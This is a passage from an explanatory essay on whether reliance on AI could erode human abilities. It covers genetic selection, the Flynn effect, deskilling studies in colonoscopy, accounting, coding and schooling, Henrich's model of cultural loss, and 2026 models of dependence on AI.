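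People have a higher mutation rate than mice, so Chebib and colleagues convert this to a loss of 0.38% per generation in humans, or about 3% in 200 years. They expect the real loss to be smaller, because inbreeding exposes harmful recessive mutations that would usually stay hidden in people, and because selection still operates in every human population. But their confidence interval extends to a loss of about 0.7% per generation in mice, or 1.2% in humans, so the experiment does not rule out Lynch's 1%. Some mutations that would matter in the wild may also have no visible effect in caged mice.

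Maxwell, in *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics*, objects that Lynch's figure for declining performance is an estimate of fitness rather than a measurement of performance. Nobody knows what fall in strength or IQ would correspond to it, so even if 1% were right, it would not mean that people get 1% less intelligent every generation. Fitness also depends on the environment. Type 1 diabetes used to kill children, but those who have insulin now usually grow up and can have children. Variants that raise the risk of diabetes may become more common as a result, but they do much less harm to fitness while insulin is available.

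Data on humans are also limited. *Relaxed selection and mutation accumulation are best studied empirically* describes most publications on the subject as editorials with rough calculations. Its authors knew of no study that had tested whether people born later in the same population carry more harmful mutations.

### Test scores changed much faster

*The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites two large analyses that found that IQ scores rose by about three points per decade during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The table compares this rise with the genetic estimates, taking 15 points as one standard deviation.

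| Change | IQ points per decade | Time to change by half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic score, as measured | 0.04 down | About 2,000 years |
| Worked example above | 0.11 down | 700 years |
| Icelandic estimate for all variants | 0.30 down | 250 years |
| Flynn effect | 3 up | 25 years |

Selection could not plausibly have produced the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade. That rate is about 0.56 standard deviations per generation. With a heritability of 0.4, parents would have to score an average of 1.4 standard deviations above the population mean (S), as they would if only the top fifth of scorers had children. Selection that strict would almost match the selection on the Russian farm foxes. Environmental changes such as better schooling and nutrition are much more likely causes.

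A rise this large could also hide a slow genetic decline, as happened in the mouse experiment. Litters there grew by 13.5% over the generations, apparently because conditions improved, and only the comparison with the thawed line suggested that mutations had reduced litter size. Researchers can't make the same comparison with humans from 1910. Kari Stefansson, one of Kong's co-authors, noted in a statement quoted by ZME Science that education levels had risen for decades despite the selection, and that people control the education system in which these genes have their effects.

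IQ scores have recently fallen in several countries, and some researchers have blamed higher fertility among less able people. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) tested this explanation with the scores of Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. If scores fell because less able parents had more children, the decline should disappear when brothers are compared, since they have the same parents. But both the earlier rise in scores and the later fall appeared within families. Bratsberg and Rogeberg, in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame*, add that low-scoring men had fewer children than other men.

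The cause of the fall is still uncertain. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, arithmetic and vocabulary scores in Norway began to drop sharply in the mid-1990s. One study it cites attributes this partly to reliance on digital tools for calculation and to outdated vocabulary tests, while a more recent one points to changes in how the tests work. If digital tools did weaken arithmetic, the decline was far too fast to be genetic.

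### What AI would have to change

AI can cause selection only if it affects how many surviving children people have, and if the people affected differ genetically from the rest. In rich countries, nearly everyone survives long enough to have children, so AI has little room to change survival. A smaller brain is also less of an advantage there than it used to be. Caesarean sections have made it safer to give birth to a baby with a large head, and few people are so short of food that a brain using less energy would help them have more children. So even if AI made a good memory useless, selection might not favour smaller brains.

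Fertility leaves more room for selection. Suppose people with good memories earn more and have more children as a result. If AI let everyone earn the same, that advantage would disappear and selection on memory would relax. Selection would turn against memory only if people with worse memories had more children than the rest. AI can relax selection in this way only where such an advantage exists, and in Iceland, people with high education scores were already having fewer children before AI could have had any effect.

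AI might have a more direct effect on fertility through relationships. Brooks discusses chatbots that act as friends or lovers, and suggests that future people might become warier of contact through screens, or less lonely without human company. If the 5% of people most attracted to AI companions had half as many children as everyone else, S for this attraction would be about −0.05, the same as in the worked example. With a heritability of 0.4, the attraction would weaken by half a standard deviation in roughly 700 years. This selection, caused by AI, would make people more resistant to AI companions but wouldn't reduce their ability to think.

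AI would also have to keep having the same effect on fertility for all that time, however much the technology and people's lives changed. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, or one-seventh of a generation.

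## What happens to people's own skills when AI does the work?

If AI has already made anyone less able, it has almost certainly done so through disuse, since four years is too short for chatbots to have changed human genes. People can get out of practice in that time. They stop doing the work themselves, and then lose the skill or never develop it. Unlike a loss through relaxed selection, this loss happens within one lifetime, children don't inherit it, and practice may reverse it.

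Research on navigation had already shown that practice can change an adult's brain. Eleanor Maguire and colleagues at University College London scanned trainee taxi drivers before and after they spent three to four years memorising London's streets. Part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, grew in those who qualified but not in those who failed. The two groups' brains had not differed at the start, so practice was the likely cause. The evidence that navigation aids have the opposite effect is weaker. Dahmani and Bohbot found that spatial memory declined more steeply over three years in people who had used satellite navigation more, but only 13 people returned for the second test.

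### Endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The centres then used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

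Before the change, doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

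A before-and-after comparison can mislead if something else changes at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the difference could be seasonal.

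The results with AI also make the fall harder to interpret. On days when the system was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found without it before the change. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same system raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case some or all of the apparent skill loss isn't real. Or perhaps the doctors had become less careful even when using the AI.

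Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice probably doesn't explain it, because the doctors still performed at least 82% as many colonoscopies without AI as they had before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the system made the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. Doctors might correct such a change in attention much faster than they could regain a lost skill.

### When the AI is taken away

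*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether skills recover. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
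|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

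That may be right, but the trial doesn't show that anyone recovered. Nobody tested the doctors without AI during the middle phase, so we don't know whether they had lost any skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and may never have relied on it. The trial could also have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase about two years after they started, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss.

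A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without it over three years at a Japanese hospital, after half of its endoscopy rooms had received an AI system. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the system arrived got better even without its help, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered only one centre and that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

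The evidence on endoscopists is mixed. One study found a loss of skill while doctors were switching between working with and without AI, but a longer study of doctors in a similar position found none. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI in a random order. Researchers could also test the doctors repeatedly after removing the AI to see how long any loss lasted.

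### Accountants who lost their software

Managers at a company in Finland removed software that handled the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, whose cost accountants spread over their years of use. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, found that the removal exposed a loss of skill and disrupted the employees' work. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the accountants could not complete the task without the software, and this caused major problems for clients.

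*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) explains how people could lose their skills without anyone noticing. As people rely more on automation, both they and their employer become complacent. Workers pay less attention to what the software is doing, make less effort to maintain their skills and check the results less carefully. Their skills then decline, but the accounts still look right. Similarly, the rice fungus seemed healthy until researchers removed its bacteria. In Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI*, Penttinen says the team learned of the case only because someone at the company mentioned it in passing.

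This is good evidence that withdrawing a system can reveal dependence, but it doesn't show how much skill each accountant had lost. Nobody had tested them before the software was introduced, and any who joined later may never have learned the task. The company was also going through a major reorganisation, which could have caused some of the disruption. Finally, the software was ordinary automation, and an accountant who works with a chatbot might stay either more or less involved in the task.

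### Engineers learning a new tool

Failure to learn is easier to study than skill loss, because researchers can teach people something new and test them the same day. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. All of the engineers completed two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant during the tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

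Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without in its summary of the trial. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points, so the average without AI was probably closer to 65%. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. They trailed the others most on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how.

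More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and experienced engineers also scored lower with AI. As Greengrass argued about doctors, people can fail to learn at any stage of a career.

How the engineers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| What participants did with the AI | Number of people | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
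| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and the engineers chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn, and might have scored well anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. The assistant was a chatbot that answered questions, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents that do the work without being asked at each step.

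### Answers and hints in school mathematics

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial in a Turkish high school that avoided self-selection by randomly assigning different versions of an AI tool. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students, in sessions that covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum. Some students practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had either GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor. According to Knowledge at Wharton, GPT Tutor used input from teachers and gave students hints instead of the answer.

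Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the textbook group on the practice problems, but 17% worse once they no longer had the AI. Students with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice, and its hints and other safeguards largely prevented the later harm, but they did not show a similar gain when working alone. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both tools were helping students learn.

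*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. In the largest experiment, people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 71% of them, compared with 77% in the control group. An earlier version found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but it excluded weak participants more effectively from the control group than from the AI group. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% and the control group 89%.

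The damage seemed to be concentrated among people who asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final fraction problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People who had the assistant but chose not to use it solved 89%. The control group also worked without AI but did worse, so the people who chose not to use it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same may be true of those who asked for hints, so the Turkish trial is better evidence that hints protect learning.

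People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, although in the largest experiment this difference was clear only for those who had asked it for answers. Like the dogs that gave up on a closed box, they may have been capable of solving the problems they skipped. Their pay didn't depend on how many answers they got right, so they may have decided the effort wasn't worthwhile without the AI. Even if their ability was unchanged, a student who gives up in every lesson would learn less.

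### Millions of mathematics problems

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues looked for the same effect outside experiments, using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can easily paste a word problem into a chatbot, but ALEKS's graph problems require them to read a plot and move things on the screen. If students were using AI to avoid work, they should have started spending less time on word problems than on graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

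Over the next eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high-school students and did not detectably change among ten-year-olds. In a separate set of placement tests, students also got faster at word problems, but only when unsupervised.

To find out whether students had learned less, the researchers examined 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. They estimated that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer fell by 0.026 per quarter for word problems relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, the odds were multiplied by

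e^(−0.026 × 11) ≈ 0.75

This is a 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer. Students who would otherwise have got 70% of these questions right would get about 64%. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from a 2% to a 44% fall. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

The records don't show who used AI, and several of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform. A general decline in reading could also make word problems harder without affecting graphs, but it wouldn't explain why students became faster and more accurate only when they were unsupervised. AI is the most plausible explanation for that pattern, though the size of its effect on learning is much less certain.

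### Studies that found benefits

AI doesn't always hinder learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested 274 people on mathematics problems. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who had no help. The difference between the gains from ChatGPT's help and from human tutors' help was not statistically significant. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI performed better in their later colonoscopies, but it studied only six doctors.

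These results are compatible with the Turkish ones. An explanation can help a learner who would otherwise be stuck, and a trainee can learn what an adenoma looks like from a marker on a screen. But learning suffers when people take the AI's answer instead of making the attempt through which they would have learned the skill.

### The MIT essay study

A widely reported study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp while people wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than those who wrote unaided. But only 54 people took part, and only 18 returned for the last session, in which people who had used ChatGPT had to write without it. Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by small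 samples, and other researchers have criticised its analysis of the brain recordings. We'd also expect weaker connectivity while ChatGPT is doing part of the writing, so the finding doesn't show that anyone has become a worse writer.

### Can practice bring the skills back?

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so practice should restore a skill they lost by relying on AI. The 2018 study of the accountants looked at how they and their company recovered. But researchers have not yet measured a loss of skill caused by AI, taken the AI away and followed the same people until their skill returned.

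Researchers have not followed the effects of AI for long either. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after a session of about 15 minutes, and the engineers' session lasted about an hour. The school trial took place within one term. The Polish study covered the three months before and after the change, and the Japanese one covered three years. The ALEKS records cover almost three years after ChatGPT's release, but they come from successive groups of students, so they don't show what happens to one person who uses AI throughout that time. We can't tell from these studies what a doctor will be able to do after twenty years of working with AI.

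Company records of AI use show which tasks people do with AI, but not whether they are getting better or worse at doing them alone (Fan, 2026, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*). Controlled studies measure that, but in small groups and narrow settings. Fan concludes that existing measurements can't determine whether AI is eroding skill formation across the population. She proposes linking consenting users' records to their results on regular tests without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives users answers, hints or feedback.

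## How can a whole society lose a skill?

People who get out of practice can usually relearn a skill while somebody can still teach them. Cultural loss happens when too few people learn a skill well enough to pass it on, and it can be harder to reverse because the teachers are gone.

### Henrich's model

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), proposed an influential model of how such losses happen. It works in four steps:

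1. In each generation, N people try to learn a skill, such as making fishing nets. They all copy the best net-maker of the generation before.
2. Copying is imperfect, so the typical learner ends up worse than that person, by an amount α.
3. Results vary from one learner to another, by an amount that depends on β. Through luck or experiment, a few learners may surpass the person they copied.
4. The next generation copies the best of these learners.

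The more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be. Henrich assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The best of N people then exceeds the average by β ln N, while the average learner falls short of the person they copied by α − 0.577β. The change in average skill per generation is the difference between the two:

Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β)

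The skill improves only if the number of learners is above a threshold:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Suppose β is 1 and α is 7 for making nets and 4 for making clubs, which are easier to copy. The thresholds are then about 620 learners for nets and 31 for clubs.

| Number of learners | Change in net-making per generation | Change in club-making per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.48 | +3.48 |
| 300 | −0.72 | +2.28 |
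| 20 | −3.43 | −0.43 |

Only about one learner in 1,100 makes better nets than the person they copied. With 1,000 learners, the chance that at least one does is 60%, but with 300 it is only 24%. If the number of learners falls from 1,000 to 300, the nets therefore get worse in each generation, while the clubs continue to improve.

Under the formula, net-making would keep getting worse forever. Henrich supposes that people instead shift to simpler tools, which are easier to copy, until their average skill stops falling. N includes everyone whose work a learner might see, so contact with neighbouring groups raises N.

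### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. People on the mainland, 200 kilometres to the north, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed spears. Henrich puts N at roughly 800 to 1,000, based on an estimated population of 4,000.

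The bone tools show the clearest sign of a loss. At one site, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. From about 3,500 years ago, there are none. Stone tools became finer over the same period, as the model predicts for skills that are easy to copy.

The Tasmanians might have given up some tools because those tools were no longer worth making, but Henrich replies that people in similar places kept them. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a colder but similar climate and hunted similar animals. They made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. Among 23 foraging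 peoples, they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools.

However, the archaeological evidence for a broad loss is thin. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians definitely stopped making. Henrich himself allows that they may never have had some of the other missing tools. He once listed fishing as a likely loss, but the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

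Bone points also fit the model poorly. People made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. After the Tasmanians stopped making them, they still wove baskets and built bark canoes, both of which Vaesen and colleagues consider harder. If a shortage of learners removes the most difficult skills first, the bone points should have outlasted the baskets. However, while Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along as they swam.

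### Do larger populations have better tools?

The model also depends on learners copying the best performer. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents, and Vaesen and colleagues report simulations in which population size has no effect on skill if everyone does so. Henrich had anticipated part of this objection. If people copy the best performer only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, his formula becomes

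Δz = p[β ln N − (α − 0.577β)]

The change is slower, but the threshold is the same as long as p is above zero. This version assumes that nothing is lost when children copy their parents, which is optimistic because children make mistakes then too.

Vaesen and colleagues add that people can make up for a lack of gifted learners by practising more. They also do not have to abandon a tool when they get worse at using it. A community that used to net 100 fish a day and now nets 90 may keep its nets, because 90 fish may still be more than it could catch with a line, or because it has fewer people to feed.

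Comparisons between societies give the model mixed support. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, those with larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. But Vaesen and colleagues consider eight studies adequate because they also tested another explanation, and only two of those found an effect of population size. Those two results may reflect specialisation, since a large society can support full-time blacksmiths. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts tool complexity better than population density does.

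Henrich's model therefore describes a way in which a skill could disappear, but Tasmania is weak evidence that one did so for this reason.

### The Polar Inuit and the kayak

The Polar Inuit, or Inughuit, of north-west Greenland are a clearer case, because visitors recorded that the group lacked several skills and later regained them. According to *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018), the Inughuit's ancestors had arrived with kayaks, but by the 1810s the group had no kayaks, bows and arrows or fishing spears. Explorers counted 140 Inughuit in the 1850s and about 100 in the early 1860s.

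Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, attribute the loss to an epidemic in the 1820s that killed older people who knew how to make these things. Custom also required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. But that epidemic can't have started the loss, because the tools were already missing before 1820. An earlier epidemic might have had the same effect, but *Life around the North Water ecosystem* instead attributes the loss to isolation, a shrinking population and the need for wood. If wood ran out first, the Inughuit may have stopped building kayaks while they still knew how. Once the last builders had died, new wood alone would not have brought the kayak back.

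The skills returned in the 1860s with a group of about 16 people from Baffin Island in Canada. Their leader, Qillarsuaq, had headed north after killing two people, according to *Living in an oasis*. In 1903, one of the immigrants told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that the group had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks, shoot reindeer with bows, spear salmon and build snow houses with long entrance tunnels. Reindeer and salmon had been plentiful all along, but the Inughuit had not been hunting them. The newcomers in turn adopted the Inughuit sledge, which they thought better than their own.

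Many of the immigrants left after a few years, but the kayak remained in use. The Inughuit had therefore lost the knowledge and perhaps the materials, but not the ability to learn. Their population was no larger when they regained these skills than when explorers first counted it, so its small size cannot have made relearning impossible. But visiting ships and new neighbours had ended their isolation, which in Henrich's model would raise N even if the population stayed the same.

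### Animals that lost their traditions

Some animals also depend on knowledge learned from others. When wildlife managers move bighorn sheep or moose to places where their species has died out, the animals don't know where to migrate. Jesmer, Merkle and colleagues (2018), in *Is ungulate migration culturally transmitted?*, found that fewer than one in ten of the relocated sheep migrated, compared with at least 65% in long-established herds. Relocated sheep herds took about 40 years to reach the point where most of the herd migrated, and moose took about 90. Nobody taught these animals the routes, so each generation had to discover a little more and pass it on.

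A teacher can make this much faster. Conservationists raised whooping cranes in captivity and led them south behind ultralight aircraft on their first autumn migration. In *Social learning of migratory performance*, Mueller, O'Hara and colleagues (2013) studied the birds' later migrations, made without the aircraft. Cranes strayed less from a straight route when they flew with older birds, and seven years of experience in the group improved accuracy by 38%. Genetic relatedness had no detectable effect.

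The regent honeyeater, an Australian songbird, shows what can happen when learners can't find a teacher. Its numbers fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 300 in three decades, mainly because people cleared its habitat. Fathers stop singing while they raise their young, so a young male has to learn from other adult males. In *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird* (2021), Crates, Langmore and colleagues classified the songs of 146 wild males. Eighteen (12%) sang only the songs of other species, such as friarbirds and currawongs. These males had fewer other regent honeyeaters nearby. Another 20 sang a version of the usual Blue Mountains song with about half as many syllables.

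Males with unusual songs were less likely to have a mate. Crates and colleagues found these males in sparsely populated areas where females may also have been scarce, so this doesn't show that the songs put females off. The disadvantage of the shortened song has since declined as more males have come to sing it. *Conserving avian vocal culture* (Crates, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2021 researchers could no longer find the full Blue Mountains song in the wild.

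The full song now survives only in zoos. Zoo-bred males had developed a simple song because their keepers housed them away from adults while they were learning. From 2020, the keepers played them recordings of the full song and also housed them with two wild males that had joined the zoo population in 2019 and still sang it. Without those two males, the keepers would have had only recordings to teach the song with.

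Some birds can recover a lost song without a teacher. Crates and colleagues cite an experiment in which zebra finches that had never heard an adult sing developed a normal song within four generations. Zebra finches presumably inherit a preference for certain sounds, which brings each generation closer to the usual song. There is no reason to think that people inherit a similar tendency that would lead them to reinvent a lost skill such as building kayaks.

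### Fewer people learning the work

AI could reduce the number of people who learn a skill without reducing the population. If an AI system does the work that beginners used to do, employers may hire fewer beginners, and students may choose another career. People might not notice the decline for a long time. Suppose people in a profession work for 40 years, and the profession suddenly halves its intake. Ten years later, it is only an eighth smaller and has nearly as many experienced teachers as before.

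Henrich's formula suggests that common skills would be fairly safe. Millions of people learn to write computer programs, so the number of learners could fall a long way before it approached any plausible threshold. A much smaller drop could bring a rare kind of surgery with a few dozen trainees close to the threshold.

The formula also suggests that a skill becoming harder to learn can matter more than a fall in the number of learners. Halving N subtracts 0.69β from the change in skill per generation. In the net-making example, this would turn a gain of 0.48 into a loss of 0.21. If AI instead took over the easy cases on which beginners practise, and α rose from 7 to 8 as a result, the number of learners required would rise from about 620 to nearly 1,700, so 1,000 learners would no longer be enough.

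A fall in enrolment in a subject would be only an indirect sign that a skill was in danger. Suppose enrolment in computer science degrees fell by 18%. The students who still enrolled might be the keenest, and many people learn to program outside a degree. Even if the fall meant 18% fewer learners, it would subtract only 0.2β in Henrich's model. That would turn improvement into decline only if the number of learners had been less than about 22% above the threshold.

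Records might also protect a skill. In Henrich's model, each generation can copy only the one before it, so errors accumulate. If people could always return to a perfect record of the best performance, the average net-maker in the example would stay about 6.4 units below that performance instead of getting worse each generation. But this works only if people keep trying to learn and the record contains what they need. A textbook can preserve a proof almost completely, but it is less likely to preserve how hard a surgeon should pull on a thread.

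An AI system could reduce α by teaching better than a book, because it can answer questions and correct mistakes. But a system that can perform a task can't necessarily teach it. If the only usable knowledge of a skill is inside the system, people will lose access to that knowledge when the system fails, which is when they would need the skill.

### Models of irreversible dependence

Two mathematical models from 2026 attempt to describe how reliance on AI could become permanent. In the first, Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use two linked equations for people's capability, H, and the share of work that they delegate to AI, D. Both range from 0 to 1. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with Henrich's, the equations are

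dH/dt = r(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − fHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[g(K − H) + sD]

In the first equation, people learn at a rate r from the work they still do themselves and forget at a rate f in proportion to what they delegate. In the second, K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating. Their sensitivity to the AI's advantage is g, and the strength of peer pressure is s.

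Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with different values of K. Human capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and about 0.05 at 0.95. They conclude that K has a critical threshold at about 0.85. On their measure, which compares AI and human scores on four tests, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023.

In the equations, full human capability remains stable until K reaches 1, with no sudden change at 0.85. The lower threshold appears only in the simulations, where random events tip individuals into dependence, and it moves between about 0.82 and 0.92 when other settings change. Park and colleagues call this threshold a hypothesis and say that current evidence supports only their rates of forgetting. Even those rates, which come from studies such as the Polish colonoscopy study and the Turkish school trial, are rough. Each is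 based on a single measured decline, which can't test whether the equations have the right shape.

Much of the collapse follows from the second equation. In the model, people start delegating less only if they are sufficiently better than the AI. Once K reaches 1, nobody can be better, so people delegate more and more until they do nothing themselves and forget everything. The model leaves out people who do a task for pleasure, for training or because the law requires it. For example, people still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades.

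The equation for delegation also implies that if everyone has delegated everything, that state remains stable even when K is 0, because peer pressure keeps people delegating to an AI that can't do anything. In reality, people whose AI had stopped working would have to try the task themselves.

### Would doing a fifth of the work be enough?

Park and colleagues also tested a rule that people must do some of their tasks without AI. When K was 0.9, doing 20% of tasks this way raised capability from 0.159 to 0.305, on a scale where 1 is full capability. They correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability than the baseline, but they are wrong to say in their introduction that it preserves "the majority of human capability", because people who follow the rule have still lost about 70% of it. Doing 40% of tasks without AI raised capability only to 0.53.

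The benefit also depends heavily on how fast people learn compared with how fast they forget. If D is fixed at 0.8 in the first equation, capability settles at the levels below.

| Learning rate compared with forgetting rate | Capability when people do 20% of the work |
|---|---|
| 20 times as fast | 0.80 |
| 10 times as fast | 0.61 |
| 5 times as fast | 0.23 |
| 4 times as fast | 0.10 |

Doing a fifth of the work could therefore be ample practice for one skill and nearly useless for another. The finding gives some reason to expect that regular practice helps, but this is already an assumption in the first equation.

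The claim of irreversibility also assumes that people with little capability learn very slowly. Park and colleagues say that a society that delegated its work for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. The first equation implies that if people stopped delegating completely, capability would take about 4.6/r to rise from zero to one half. With r at 0.013 per year, the rate that best fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries, this is about 350 years. But children start with no mathematics and learn a great deal of it in ten years of school. Recovery could take centuries only if teachers, books and other means of instruction had also disappeared, and the model doesn't include any of these.

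In the second model, decline is only one possible outcome. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, represent people by two quantities: their ability to reason about new problems and the knowledge they have accumulated. AI can strengthen or weaken the effect of each quantity on itself and on the other. If AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge enough, there is no longer a stable state in which people have both. With other settings, the two quantities rise and fall in a repeating cycle. Jolakoski and colleagues describe irreversible decline as a hypothesis that studies have not yet established.

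Researchers could test whether the loss is irreversible by withdrawing AI from groups that had relied on it to different degrees. In Park and colleagues' model, groups that had kept some skill should recover quickly, while those that had lost nearly all of it should barely improve. If even those groups recovered within a few years once they had good teachers, their loss would be more like that of the Inughuit, who needed only wood and a few people who knew how to build a kayak.

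## Where does the comparison with domestication break down?

People who rely on AI differ from farm animals in several ways. For example, a surgeon's children don't inherit her training the way lambs inherit the calm temperament that farmers bred into sheep. Some of these differences make a decline in human abilities less likely, while others could make it faster or more dangerous than any decline in sheep.

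### Nobody breeds people

No AI system or AI company decides which people have children, the way farmers decide which cows have calves. Defenders of the comparison can reply that relaxed selection doesn't need a breeder, since cavefish lost their eyes without one.

This reply shows that genetic loss is possible, but most of the evidence from farm animals can't support it, because people chose which animals bred. Any genetic change in people would also probably take centuries or longer. The objection therefore succeeds against the most alarming version of the comparison, in which AI shrinks human brains as domestication shrank those of cattle.

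### Skills are learned

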